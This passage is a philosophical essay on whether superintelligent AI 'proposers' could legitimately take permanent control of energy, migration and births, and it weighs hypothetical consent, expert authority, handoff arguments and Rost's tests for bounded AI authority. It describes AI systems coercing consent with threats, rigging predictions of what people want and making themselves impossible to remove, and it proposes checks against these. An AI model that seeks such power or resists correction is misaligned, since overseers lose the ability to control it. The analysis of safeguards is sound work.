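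Yudkowsky calls the essay "already obsolete" in the essay itself, but he is referring to his having confused a procedure for starting the process with a description of a good place to live, and he did not abandon the idea. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki article last updated in 2023, he restates it as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and knew themselves perfectly. But he now recommends it only to designers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated goal. Another wiki entry, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lists two main problems: the idea is difficult to carry out, and people's wishes might not converge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discussed the proposal at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), noted that someone would also have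 to decide whose wishes to include.

The proposers could not simply cite Yudkowsky in support. He says that the result of the extrapolation "has no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. He also thinks that a human who has explained everything to Fred should accept it if Fred still refuses, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running one another's lives. Non-human agents might lack those faults, but if they stood to gain permanent power from the answer, they would have a strong motive to get it wrong.

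### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing about Rawls in 1973, objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all." Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A buyer cannot demand it for $100 on Wednesday because the owner would have agreed on Monday. Showing that a wiser owner would have sold would not help the buyer either, because the actual owner has not sold it.

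Dworkin allowed that imagined agreements can make a point about fairness. If poker players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, one of them may say that everyone would have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. The winning player never agreed to this. The remark means that throwing in the hand is so obviously fair that only someone about to win would object. But then fairness is the reason to throw it in, and the imagined agreement adds no further reason.

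Estlund defends Rawls and Scanlon against the charge that the imagined agreement is superfluous. Rawls's parties ask which principles would serve them best, and Scanlon's people ask what they can accept for their own reasons. The theorist asks a further question: what could all of them agree on? This seems right as a defense of their theories of justice and morality, but it does not turn the imagined agreement into a transfer of power. If people behind the veil of ignorance would choose 20 years of emergency rule, that is a reason for the population to vote for it, but the proposers cannot claim the authority of that vote before it happens.

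Normative consent holds up better against the painting example, because Estlund never says that Joe has made a contract. Estlund also points out that consent theorists use fictions themselves, since they treat someone who agreed at gunpoint as if she had not agreed. But his reply works only where refusing is wrong, and refusing permanent control seems permissible. The painting example is a serious problem for coherent extrapolated volition. Fred may be glad to receive box B, but his gratitude afterwards doesn't mean he agreed beforehand, and the extrapolated Fred who would have agreed is not a real person who can make an agreement.

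### Who does the calculating?

In the worked case, the proposers would work out what the population would agree to, and they would gain if the answer were yes. Even without lying, they could choose among many ways to interpret "if people knew more." Yudkowsky saw this danger in human programmers. He would let them try again if the first result was terrible, but only about three times, and he calls it gerrymandering to search through acceptable methods for one that suits oneself. Suppose each method has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding that the population would accept permanent control. Someone who tries three methods has a 14% chance of getting that answer at least once. With sixteen methods the chance is 56%, and with a hundred it is over 99%.

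The problem is less severe for Rawls, Scanlon and Estlund, because people can do most of the reasoning themselves. Anyone can imagine not knowing her place in society or dispute the claim that it would be wrong to refuse. The population would depend on the proposers mainly for facts, such as the 3% figure and the need for permanent control, whereas with extrapolated volition it would also depend on them for the verdict.

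One check would be to compare the proposers' predictions with answers people actually give. An independent body could choose 500 adults by lot, keep them out of contact with the proposers, and give them a year to study the plan and question outside experts. Before the year began, the proposers would deposit a sealed prediction of the group's final vote. If they predicted 80% in favor and the group split evenly, nobody should trust their account of what the whole population would want after a thousand years of reflection. The check would delay the plan by a year, with the accompanying risk of about 1.8%.

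Checking the proposers' predictions about what people would agree to would test only what Yudkowsky calls short-distance wishes, those that people would recognize as their own after hearing the reasons. For these, it would be simpler to give everyone the reasons and hold a vote. Nobody could check predictions about wishes that living people would find incomprehensible. The proposers could also predict accurately whenever someone could check and lie about the rest.

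Yudkowsky suggests a "Last Judge" as a final safeguard, a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answers only yes or no. He is uneasy about the idea because an American of 1800 shown the year 2000 might have vetoed that future over interracial marriage, and a judge today could make a similar mistake. A judge who saw only what the proposers chose to show would also be of little use. The population would need judges with their own sources of information, and a shutdown mechanism that the proposers could not disable.

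A further safeguard would be to let the proposers' predictions about what a better-informed population would decide count only against their plan. A prediction that people would refuse is easier to believe because the proposers give up power by reporting it. If they predict that people would accept, they should still have to ask the actual population for its consent.

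## The view that better decisions give authority without consent

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) imagines a flight on which someone has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot treat the patient himself, but he can tell another passenger what to do. That passenger ought to follow the doctor's orders, whether or not she agreed to. Some philosophers think political authority can work in much the same way. If they are right, the proposers could gain authority by deciding better than the population would, without winning a vote or predicting what people would want after long reflection.

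### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known view of this kind. He called it the "service conception" because it treats authority as a service to the people under it. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer rests on two conditions:

1. The normal justification thesis: an agent normally has authority over a person if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the agent's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
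2. The independence condition: the matter must be one on which it is better for her to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself.

Raz holds that reasons are facts, and that a person can have a reason without knowing it. Someone in a burning building has a reason to leave even if she hasn't noticed the fire. Raz also requires an authority to base its directives mainly on reasons that apply to the people it directs.

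Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The members want the club to run well, and the board is better placed than any one of them to weigh the fun against the hazards. Once the board has ruled, a member should not weigh them again each time she brings her children to the water. In Raz's terms, the ban gives her an "exclusionary reason," a reason not to act on certain other reasons, though she can still think the board made a mistake.

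Consent matters very little in this theory. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that Raz thinks people can validly consent only to an authority that is already legitimate on other grounds. Their consent can express trust, and it may make a government legitimate if it falls just short of the conditions. Unanimous consent could not give authority to proposers who decided badly, and proposers who decided well might have it even if everyone refused.

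### The plan under Raz's test

Because Raz's conditions concern particular people and particular matters, the proposers could have authority over energy but not over births. Suppose the danger grows with the amount of energy people use, in ways that no human can calculate. Every adult already has a strong reason not to help kill ten million people. If she would act on that reason better by following the proposers' limits than by relying on her own guesses, the normal justification thesis supports obeying them. The independence condition is also easy to meet, since few people care about working out their own electricity allowance.

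Births are different because the independence condition protects what Raz calls autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives through their choices. Viehoff gives the example of romance, where acting on one's own judgment may matter more than choosing correctly, and having a child seems at least as personal. A couple's freedom to decide would still count for less if one more birth could kill everyone. The proposers would therefore have to show how much their control over births lowers the risk, separately from the rest of the plan.

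Under Raz's test, the proposers also have authority only for as long as people do better by obeying them. If the danger ends after 20 years, the energy limits lose their original justification, and the proposers need a new one.

In version 2, where the proposers themselves threaten the harm, people would still be safer if they obeyed. But Viehoff distinguishes a duty to obey from a reason to avoid punishment, and a population that gives in to a threat has the same kind of reason as a traveler who hands his wallet to a highwayman. Version 4 is harder for Raz. The proposers refuse to remove the danger unless they get power, but once in power they might base every directive on the population's interests. The normal justification thesis compares obeying with not obeying, and the proposers have made not obeying worse than it needed to be. Raz can reply that his two conditions are not always sufficient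 and that other moral considerations may count against an authority, in which case the objection to version 4 would rest on those considerations.

Scott Hershovitz raises a similar problem in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, arguing that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, his complaint is that the thesis would not deny legitimacy to rational and expert dictators. That essay rejects the charge that Raz puts no limits on what an authority may command, but finds Hershovitz's complaint about procedure stronger. This complaint is especially relevant to the proposers, who might be the most rational and expert dictators imaginable.

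### Checking the proposers' record

Raz adds that people must be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, that an authority meets his conditions. Otherwise, any benefit they get from obeying it is luck. Rost notes that people do not have to understand the authority's reasoning if they can assess its track record.

Survival alone would be weak evidence that the plan works. Suppose the population accepts the plan and 20 years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 97% if the plan works as promised, but still 70% if it does nothing. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be only about 58% confident that the plan works after the 20 years, and 52% confident after the first five.

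The proposers could build a record faster by predicting things that happen often, such as monthly power shortages. But a forecaster that also runs the power stations can make its forecasts come true. To guard against this, the population could choose how to measure the results before the plan starts, have people collect the data with their own instruments, and leave some randomly chosen districts under human management. If the proposers' districts had fewer power shortages, that would be good evidence that they manage electricity well. The comparison would provide little evidence about a catastrophe that would kill people in every district at once, or about how the proposers would behave after the testing stopped.

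Moral decisions are harder still to check. Viehoff points out that a person who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. But judging whether the proposers were right to refuse a couple a third child requires the same moral judgment that the proposers are supposed to be better at. Viehoff argues that expertise gives someone authority over a person only if that person can identify the expert more reliably than she can work out what to do herself. People with different moral views will tend to identify different experts, so no single expert is likely to have authority over a whole society. A devout farmer and a secular doctor might agree that the proposers run the grid well but disagree about their record on births.

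People can also benefit from obeying an expert without knowing that she is one, as young children do when they obey their parents just for being their parents. The population might likewise adopt a custom of obeying whoever holds a certain title. Viehoff doubts that such customs would stay useful in politics, because people who want power have an incentive to acquire the title without the expertise, and those who obey cannot tell when someone has done so. Superintelligent agents could probably acquire almost any title or mark that people chose.

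Kirby finds Raz's writings inconsistent on whether people must believe that an authority meets the conditions. If they must, a skeptic who remains unconvinced after careful inquiry owes the proposers no obedience, and Raz's view comes close to Simmons's demand for actual consent. If belief is unnecessary, the proposers might have authority over people who could never recognize it. Raz seems to accept this for human governments, since he wrote that people need governments partly to control Nazis and religious extremists, who may never accept the principles behind those governments.

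Other critics think Raz's argument supports something weaker than authority. Placani argues that meeting the conditions gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not necessarily to believe that it is. Scientists can similarly work with a theory they doubt. Quigley, in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that people would get better results from an overridable habit of obeying the state than from excluding their own reasons altogether. Both proposals would suit a trial period better than they would suit the plan, because people need to be able to drop a working assumption or a habit that turns out badly.

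### The 2026 case for handoff

In 2026, several writers argued for giving important decisions to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes one of the most ambitious cases. The author, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, thinks AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could surpass humans in three respects:

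1. Virtue: Evolution was indifferent to morality, but designers can aim for compassion and honesty.
2. Competence: Superintelligent systems could answer very hard questions, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting most of them on competition.
3. Speed: Some threats may develop faster than any human could respond.

Bentham's Bulldog wants these systems to revise their values in response to moral arguments. Nearly every past society committed serious wrongs that it did not recognize, and a system that permanently enforced present-day values would probably preserve some of ours. As evidence of virtue, the essay points to the answers that current models give, which the author finds more reasonable than most people's. But good answers in conversation are limited evidence of how a system would use power, and the essay sets six conditions for handing off most critical decisions:

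1. There is strong evidence of alignment, meaning here that the systems have no hidden schemes of their own. This could come from their behaving well in important situations where they could misbehave, or from studying their inner workings.
2. They are good at philosophy and want to find moral truths. Professional philosophers could compare them with the best humans.
3. They remain willing to change their values and do not lock in the ones they happen to have.
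4. Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make, and vastly more intelligent than humans before they take over most decisions.
6. They have succeeded at lower-stakes tasks, such as running a company, and humans have then spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

The proposers are intelligent enough, but 90 days is too short for the testing the last condition requires. Bentham's Bulldog recommends that an early handoff be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention, but the plan is permanent. Someone could therefore agree with the whole essay and still vote against the plan.

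Once AI systems have become much better at decisions than people, however, Bentham's Bulldog would not keep a human veto, just as giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his chess. Bentham's Bulldog also predicts that people would ignore much of the AI systems' moral advice, for example about the suffering of wild animals, so good advice alone would not be enough. The chess analogy works well for decisions with an agreed goal, such as keeping the lights on. It works less well for decisions about births, where people disagree about the goal. A beginner who is playing her own game, rather than interfering in Carlsen's, may also reasonably prefer to choose her own moves and lose, and Raz's independence condition protects that kind of preference.

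Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies to the charge that handoff would disenfranchise humanity. One is that continued human rule might exclude far more beings if most future minds are digital. Another is that voting may matter only for its results. Societies already exclude children from voting, let representatives make most decisions, and do not ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop. But children grow up and representatives face new elections, while the population would never regain its power after a handoff.

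The essay also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI systems direct the use of more distant resources. This answers the charge better, because people would still decide about their own energy, migration and births. Finally, Bentham's Bulldog argues that handoff could benefit billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised, and compares this to taking away one person's vote to prevent a global war. Many people would accept that trade, but it shows at most that a good enough result can justify overriding someone's right to vote, not that those who override it acquire a right to that person's obedience.

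Scott Alexander makes an argument more concerned with human interests in *Against Against Handover* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He distinguishes two views that critics often confuse. "Successionism" is the view that AI should take over from humans even if this means killing them or trampling their interests. "Handoverism" is the view that humans should put their own interests first, but that aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests well. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible.

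Alexander's main argument is that the state is a provider of services such as coordination, public order and redistribution. If robots collected trash more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would eventually use robots. Alexander thinks the same should go for legislators, and that anyone who objects may be treating the state as an expression of national or ethnic pride. But people could also object because robot legislators might be harder to replace than a bad trash collector, and could have far more power over people's lives, such as deciding how many children they may have. Simmons's insurance company also provides a useful service, but it cannot bill people who never bought a policy.

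Alexander's proposals give humans more of a say than the comparison with trash collection suggests. The mildest is to build military AI systems that are loyal to democracy itself. Would-be tyrants today need the cooperation of workers and soldiers, but if machines replaced both, a few officials commanding the machines could seize power. A stronger proposal is a constitutional amendment that would let an AI system run for president. A third would give each citizen an AI delegate, which she could override, to negotiate and vote as she would if better informed.

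Viehoff points out that even if expertise does not give anyone a right to obedience, it can be a good reason to choose someone for an office whose authority has another basis, such as a fair election. An elected AI president would hold such an office. The proposers could ask the population for an office like this, with a fixed term and limited powers, but they are asking for a position they would keep without ever facing re-election.

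### Handing off decisions and handing off trust

Alexander's military systems would make few political decisions, but everyone would depend on them not to seize power. In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguished between handing off *decisions* and handing off *trust*. People hand off decisions when they let AI systems make them, even if a human formally approves each choice, so long as that person in practice accepts whatever the system recommends. They hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to betray them disastrously and rely on the systems not to.

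A programmer who lets an AI system choose how to organize her code hands off decisions, and she also hands off trust if the system could insert a security flaw she would never notice. Kokotajlo also compares AI systems to candidates to run a nonprofit. The board may be sure that a candidate would never lie and would leave if fired, but still not want her to make the decisions, because she takes bigger risks than it would like.

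People who agree to let the proposers make decisions may not have agreed to trust them. To enforce the plan, the proposers might need to control the power stations, the borders and everyone's medical records, and with those they could probably take over the courts and the press as well. A voter may be willing to let them set energy limits but not to depend on their goodwill for everything else. Because consent is usually narrow, an honest ballot would include a separate question on whether people accept that nobody could stop the proposers from taking more power than the plan gives them.

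That question makes sense only if the proposers could not take over without the plan. Kokotajlo allows that handing off trust may be justified when the alternatives are worse, as in an arms race close to war, and a 30% chance of extinction might also qualify. Worse alternatives give people a reason to accept the risk, but they don't show that people have accepted it.

### The expert/boss fallacy

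Arguments for rule by superior minds are a form of epistocracy, which means rule by those most likely to decide correctly. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the basic argument:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. A small elite knows these answers.
3. If there are such answers, those who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats deny one of the first two steps. Estlund is willing to grant both but rejects the third as an instance of the expert/boss fallacy. He argues that nobody has authority over others without a justification that every "qualified," or roughly reasonable, point of view could accept. Whoever the supposed experts are, some reasonable people will doubt their expertise.

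Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to epistocracy. The disagreement objection is that people will reasonably disagree about who the better judges are. The demographic objection is that even a well-informed group may have biases that spoil its decisions. For example, giving extra votes to university graduates might also give extra votes to the rich.

The proposers could partly overcome the disagreement objection. If they repeatedly solved engineering problems that no one else could solve, it would be unreasonable to doubt their skill at engineering. But the plan also involves judgments about how much freedom a given amount of safety is worth, and a reasonable person could doubt that skill at engineering brings skill at making those judgments. The demographic objection takes a different form, since the proposers do not belong to any human class. But they may share an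 origin, and with it a flaw that nobody has thought to test for, such as indifference to something that people value but rarely mention.

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Estlund's principle rules out less than it seems to. If nearly everyone in a country were a Nazi, Estlund would not count their objections as qualified, so his principle would not prevent an enlightened few from ruling them. Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that suspecting unknown biases cannot settle the matter, because an ordinary majority may have them too. The proposers could likewise argue that any human government may have unknown biases.

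His own argument against the third step is that different procedures make different options available. Even if everyone could identify the experts, the best decision open to the experts might be worse than a second-rate decision open to the people as a whole. People may resist rules that others impose, or put less effort into carrying them out. Suppose a scheme designed by experts would cut a risk to 3% with everyone's full cooperation, but only to 12% with the cooperation it would actually get. A clumsier scheme that people had chosen for themselves might cut the risk to 8% because they would follow it. It would then be a mistake to put the experts in charge, even though their design is better.

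This argument is weaker against rulers who do not need cooperation. Superintelligent agents might be able to enforce every rule, and the 3% in the worked case may already allow for people who resist. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that his argument does not rule out epistocracy where it would produce the best results. He also mentions, but does not rely on, the possibility that self-government is valuable in itself. If it is, the proposers could not provide that good by ruling, however well they ruled.

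The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, answers Estlund differently. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan agrees that expertise does not justify power over others. A nutritionist may not force people to follow a diet, even one that would be good for them. He relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet," which holds that when citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies not giving them authority over others. On this view, an ignorant voter is a problem because she exercises power over everyone else.

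In the worked case, Brennan's tenet could justify taking power away from some voters, but not giving any to the proposers. Citizens who can judge ordinary policies do not become incompetent when a much cleverer agent arrives, so a defender of the plan could not argue that the proposers are the only competent candidates left. If the plan is so far beyond human understanding that nobody is competent to judge it, the tenet also undermines a vote in favor, because five million voters would be imposing a plan they did not understand on three million others.

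## The view that a people cannot consent this power away

Suppose all eight million adults vote for the plan. They understand it, nobody has threatened them, and the proposers are as capable and kind as they appear. Some philosophers think that even this vote would be void, because a people has no power to give away permanent control over itself. There are four arguments for this view, though some of them would show only that the population has a reason to vote no, not that the vote would be void.

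### Slavery by agreement

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau was answering the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had argued that if a man can make himself a slave, a whole people can give itself to a king. Rousseau denied both claims, for four reasons:

1. A man who gives himself away for nothing is out of his mind, and a people that did so would be a people of madmen. Madness creates no rights.
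2. Even if he could give himself away, he could not give away his children, who are born free.
3. An agreement with absolute power on one side and unlimited obedience on the other is empty. The slave can never hold the master to it, because everything the slave has belongs to the master.
4. Someone who gives up all freedom of will also gives up responsibility for what he does.

Most of these objections do not apply to the plan. The population would get something in return, a fall in risk from 30% to 3%. Rousseau rejected trading obedience for peace on the grounds that people live peacefully in dungeons too, but survival is worth more than peace, because the dead have no freedom to protect. People would also still choose their work, friends and religion, and be responsible for those choices. The agreement would be empty only if the proposers could also decide whether they had kept to its terms.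 Rousseau's point about children is harder to answer, but it concerns who must agree, not what they can agree to.

Rousseau makes a broader argument in the same book, that a people can transfer its power but not its will. It can say that it wants what a ruler wants now, but it can't commit to wanting whatever he wants tomorrow. A people that simply promises to obey stops being a people. Rousseau therefore treated governments as employees, whom the people may restrict or dismiss whenever it likes. On this argument, a people can grant a limited mandate, but even a narrow one is void if the people can't revoke it.

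Countries bind their future citizens all the time, which is a difficulty for this view. A government that borrows money for thirty years, or cedes an island by treaty, leaves its successors with no right to undo the deal. A follower of Rousseau could reply that a country without its island still governs itself. Control over births and migration is different, because whoever has it decides who the people will be.

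Rousseau also imagined an adviser much like the proposers. He wrote that discovering the best rules for a nation would take a superior intelligence that understood all the human passions and felt none of them. This lawgiver would draft the laws but have no power to enact them. That right belongs to the people, who could not give it up even if they wanted to. Under this model, the proposers could write an energy law and explain it, but the people would vote on whether to enact it.

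John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should treat a contract to become a slave as void. We leave people's choices alone because we value their freedom, and a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his. Mill thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, although ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. He doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should leave people no freedom to back out.

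The objection is therefore stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A permanent ceiling on a household's electricity resembles a debt, but a permanent say over whether a couple may have a child is much closer to the personal agreements that Mill wanted people to be able to leave. Even if the part of the plan about births were void, the population could keep following the proposers' advice for as long as it chose, just as a man whose slave contract is void may work for the same master for forty years, so long as he can quit.

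The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Mill's reasoning can also favor the plan. If freedom matters because people use it over a lifetime, a 30% chance of losing all of it may be worse than losing part of it for certain. But this argument would justify giving up control only for as long as the danger lasts.

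### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit objects to uncontrolled power even when the person who holds it never uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he discusses a slave whose kind master lets him come and go as he pleases. The slave is still not free, because he depends on the master's good mood and must be careful not to spoil it. Pettit calls this domination, and he denies that consent is enough to remove it. He argues that a power over people stops being arbitrary only when they have "the permanent possibility of effectively contesting it."

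Pettit gives an example of interference without domination in *On the People's Terms* (2012). A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she refuses to hand it over that evening, she frustrates him, but she is following instructions that he can change with a day's notice. Under the plan, the population would give up its power with no right ever to ask for it back.

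Pettit sets three conditions for a people's control over its government. Citizens must share the control equally, it must not depend on the government's willingness to go along, and it must be strong enough that people who lose a decision can attribute the loss to bad luck rather than someone else's will. Suppose the proposers refuse to let a couple have a child. To contest this effectively, the couple would need to find out the real grounds for the refusal and challenge them before a tribunal. The tribunal would need its own records and experts to assess the evidence, and a way to make the proposers comply.

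Rost doubts that reforms of this kind would be enough. When a human institution dominates people, they can narrow its mandate, strengthen oversight or replace the officials. But if the domination comes from the gap in ability between humans and superintelligent agents, improving the institution would not remove the cause.

On Pettit's view, if the proposers could impose the plan whenever they liked, they already dominate the population, and they would still do so after a no vote. The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a related problem about human beings in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), since any large enough group of your neighbors could overpower you. Pettit's view may therefore be a stronger objection to living near superintelligent agents than to consenting to their rule. Still, a yes vote would make the domination worse, because the proposers would then be running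 the power stations, which they might otherwise have to fight for, and could change the rules on births with a single message.

The proposers might also restrain one another. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of AI systems could build institutions that limit its members' power over humans, perhaps because some of them cared about human flourishing and others didn't. On Pettit's view, it would matter whether humans could use these institutions. The couple would have some control if they could appeal to a second group of systems with real power to overrule the first. If the systems checked one another only when they saw fit, the couple would still depend on the systems' goodwill.

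How much power people hand over matters less to Pettit than it does to Mill. A mandate to run only the electricity grid would involve domination if nobody could contest it, while a much wider mandate might not if people could contest how it was used. But people sometimes have good reason to put themselves in someone's power. A patient under anesthesia is at her surgeon's mercy, and her consent to the operation is still valid. She also has a hospital and a legal system to protect her, and she expects the surgeon's power over her to end within hours.

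### A record of moral achievement

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill also worried about what sort of human beings would develop under a despot of superhuman mental energy who managed all the affairs of a passive people. Donahue's *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025) raises a related worry about what a people can accomplish together.

Donahue thinks the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any human or group of humans. He offers a different one, the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, which is that epistocracy denies peoples an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these steps:

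1. A people can achieve something morally important together, as when a country abolishes slavery after decades of campaigning.
2. The achievement belongs to the people only if the people made the decision.
3. A good political system gives a people adequate opportunity for such achievements.
4. Under epistocracy, someone else makes the important decisions.
5. So epistocracy is flawed even when every decision is correct.

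One reply is that people would still have plenty to achieve, since the plan leaves them in charge of their schools, prisons and treatment of animals, and they could still run charities. The strength of this reply depends largely on what counts as an "adequate" opportunity. But migration is one of the subjects on which countries have earned the most credit and shame. If the proposers decided how many refugees to admit, the population could be kind to those who arrived but could take no credit for letting them in.

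Choosing wise rulers could be a moral achievement for the people who voted, as a defender of the plan might argue, but not for their grandchildren. The grandchildren would be more like the heirs of someone who set up a permanent donation to charity. The heirs would deserve no praise for the donation, even though the money would do just as much good.

The harm to victims is a more serious problem for Donahue. A people's record also includes crimes, and its moral achievements often consist of ending its own wrongs. If a superior ruler had abolished slavery in 1700, millions would have escaped it. It would be grotesque to tell them to wait so that their enslavers' descendants could take credit for freeing them. Donahue could answer that achievement is one value among several, and that it counts against permanent rule by AI but not against every rescue. In the worked case, though, the proposers'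 offer includes a rescue, and a population that dies out adds nothing more to its record.

Even if Donahue's argument is sound, it does not void the vote, because people can give up opportunities for achievement, as a talented surgeon does when she retires at forty. The argument does give the population reason to vote no, and to prefer proposers who advise over proposers who decide. It comes closer to voiding the vote as it applies to later generations, who would lose these opportunities without having given them up.

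### Rost's six tests

Rost does not argue from the nature of freedom or achievement. He takes the requirements that people already place on unelected bodies such as central banks, and checks whether a superintelligent system could meet them. He deliberately picks a favorable case, in which the system at least tries to do its job. His "bounded superintelligent authority" has to satisfy five conditions:

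1. An artificial system far more capable than any human or human institution has a defined role in government.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a particular area, such as monitoring threats to human survival.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system's role.
5. The arrangement ends unless people reauthorize it at regular intervals.

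The plan meets the first condition and perhaps the next two, since it names three areas and leaves the rest alone. It fails the last two completely. Any problem Rost finds in the bounded authority should therefore be at least as serious in the plan. He applies six tests and rejects any proposal that fails even one.

| Test | What it requires | Result for the bounded authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A right to rule, with reasons that citizens can assess | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
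| Accountability | Openness, a duty to explain decisions, and effective sanctions | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct the system or shut it down | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is uncertain |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest what the system does | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system acts only where lower levels of government cannot cope | Structural failure that better design might fix |
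| Institutional resilience | Government keeps working if the system breaks down | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however people built the system and would grow with the gap in ability. The failure of legitimacy depends on his assumption that the system's reasoning would be incomprehensible, not just opaque.

Subsidiarity fails because the system's powers would tend to spread. Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislators who admire the system's work could give it more to do. In a crisis, the system could exceed its mandate and win approval afterward because it had succeeded. The boundaries between subjects are also vague, so proposers in charge of energy might reasonably claim a say over housing and transport. Rost suggests a different remedy for each: a constitution that is hard to amend, rules for crises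 written in advance, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes.

Such limits need to be binding. Under European Union rules, national parliaments can object that a draft law takes over matters better left to member states. If enough of them object, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission did not accept their objection, but it withdrew the proposal, saying that it lacked support among national governments. Without binding limits, the proposers might likewise give way to the population only when they had their own reasons to.

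An arrangement that puts a single system in charge of essential decisions is not resilient, because that system is a single point of failure. Several systems checking one another might fix this, but that would mean giving up a unified authority.

Rost also thinks that several safeguards on a superintelligent system would fail together, whereas at a central bank one can fail while the others still work. Understanding the system's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions would all require people to evaluate it independently, so if they cannot do that, they lose all three safeguards at once. If three safeguards each miss one serious abuse in ten and work independently, all three will miss the same abuse only one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same panel of experts, and the panel misses one abuse in ten, they will all miss that abuse too, and together they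 will protect the population hardly better than one would.

An obvious objection is that Rost's result is circular. He takes his tests from theories that require citizens to understand and contest their government, then applies them to a ruler he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged them to fail everything. He also says that each failure might reveal a limitation in the theory as well as a problem with the ruler. The second reply is more convincing, but it weakens his verdict because, as he acknowledges, someone could still develop a theory under which such rule is legitimate. He therefore argues only that formal authorization means little when the people who give it cannot meaningfully contest what the ruler does, not that no consent could ever be enough.

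### Power that people can take back

If the population could withdraw its consent, that would answer much of Rousseau, Mill and Pettit's case against the plan. The proposers would have permission only as long as the population continued to consent, so one vote could not settle the matter for good. Similarly, a patient who signs a consent form in January can still refuse treatment in June.

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with great power to deal with a particular problem for at most six months. In the most famous case, which Rost recounts, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rousseau approved of the short term, and added that a dictator could silence the laws but not make new ones. Mill also accepted temporary dictatorship in extreme need, provided that the dictator used his power to remove obstacles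 to the people's freedom.

The six-month limit did not last. In 82 BC, after Sulla won a civil war, the Roman people passed a law that made him dictator with power to remake the state and no time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC, a few weeks before his assassination. Sulla's law is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who relies on a vote, because the Romans used one to remove the time limit that had protected them.

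Rost attributes the office's earlier success to the dictator's circumstances. He was not much more capable than other Romans, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he hadn't. The proposers, by contrast, would be far more capable than everyone else and might not care about their reputation among humans.

AI systems might still voluntarily return decisions to humans after a handoff. One suggestion from 2026 is that this is likely enough for people to keep their own institutions in place. A critic replied that keeping the institutions is not enough. A parliament can go on meeting after its members have lost the ability to govern, and reviewing someone else's proposals does not give them practice in making hard decisions. If the AI systems perform well, nobody will notice the loss, and paying for human backups will look wasteful.

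A revocable version of the worked case might therefore look like this:

1. The proposers control energy for two years. Their powers then lapse unless a majority of adults, including everyone who has come of age since the last vote, renews them.
2. On migration and births, the proposers give advice and the population's own government decides.
3. Human crews run some of the power stations throughout, and for one week each year they run all of them.
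4. The proposers may not do anything that would make their removal impossible, such as dismantling the old grid.
5. A court with its own engineers decides whether the proposers have kept to these terms.

The automatic lapse is important because it requires the proposers to win people's support again every two years. If ending the arrangement instead required a repeal vote, apathy, confusion or a postponed election would keep them in power.

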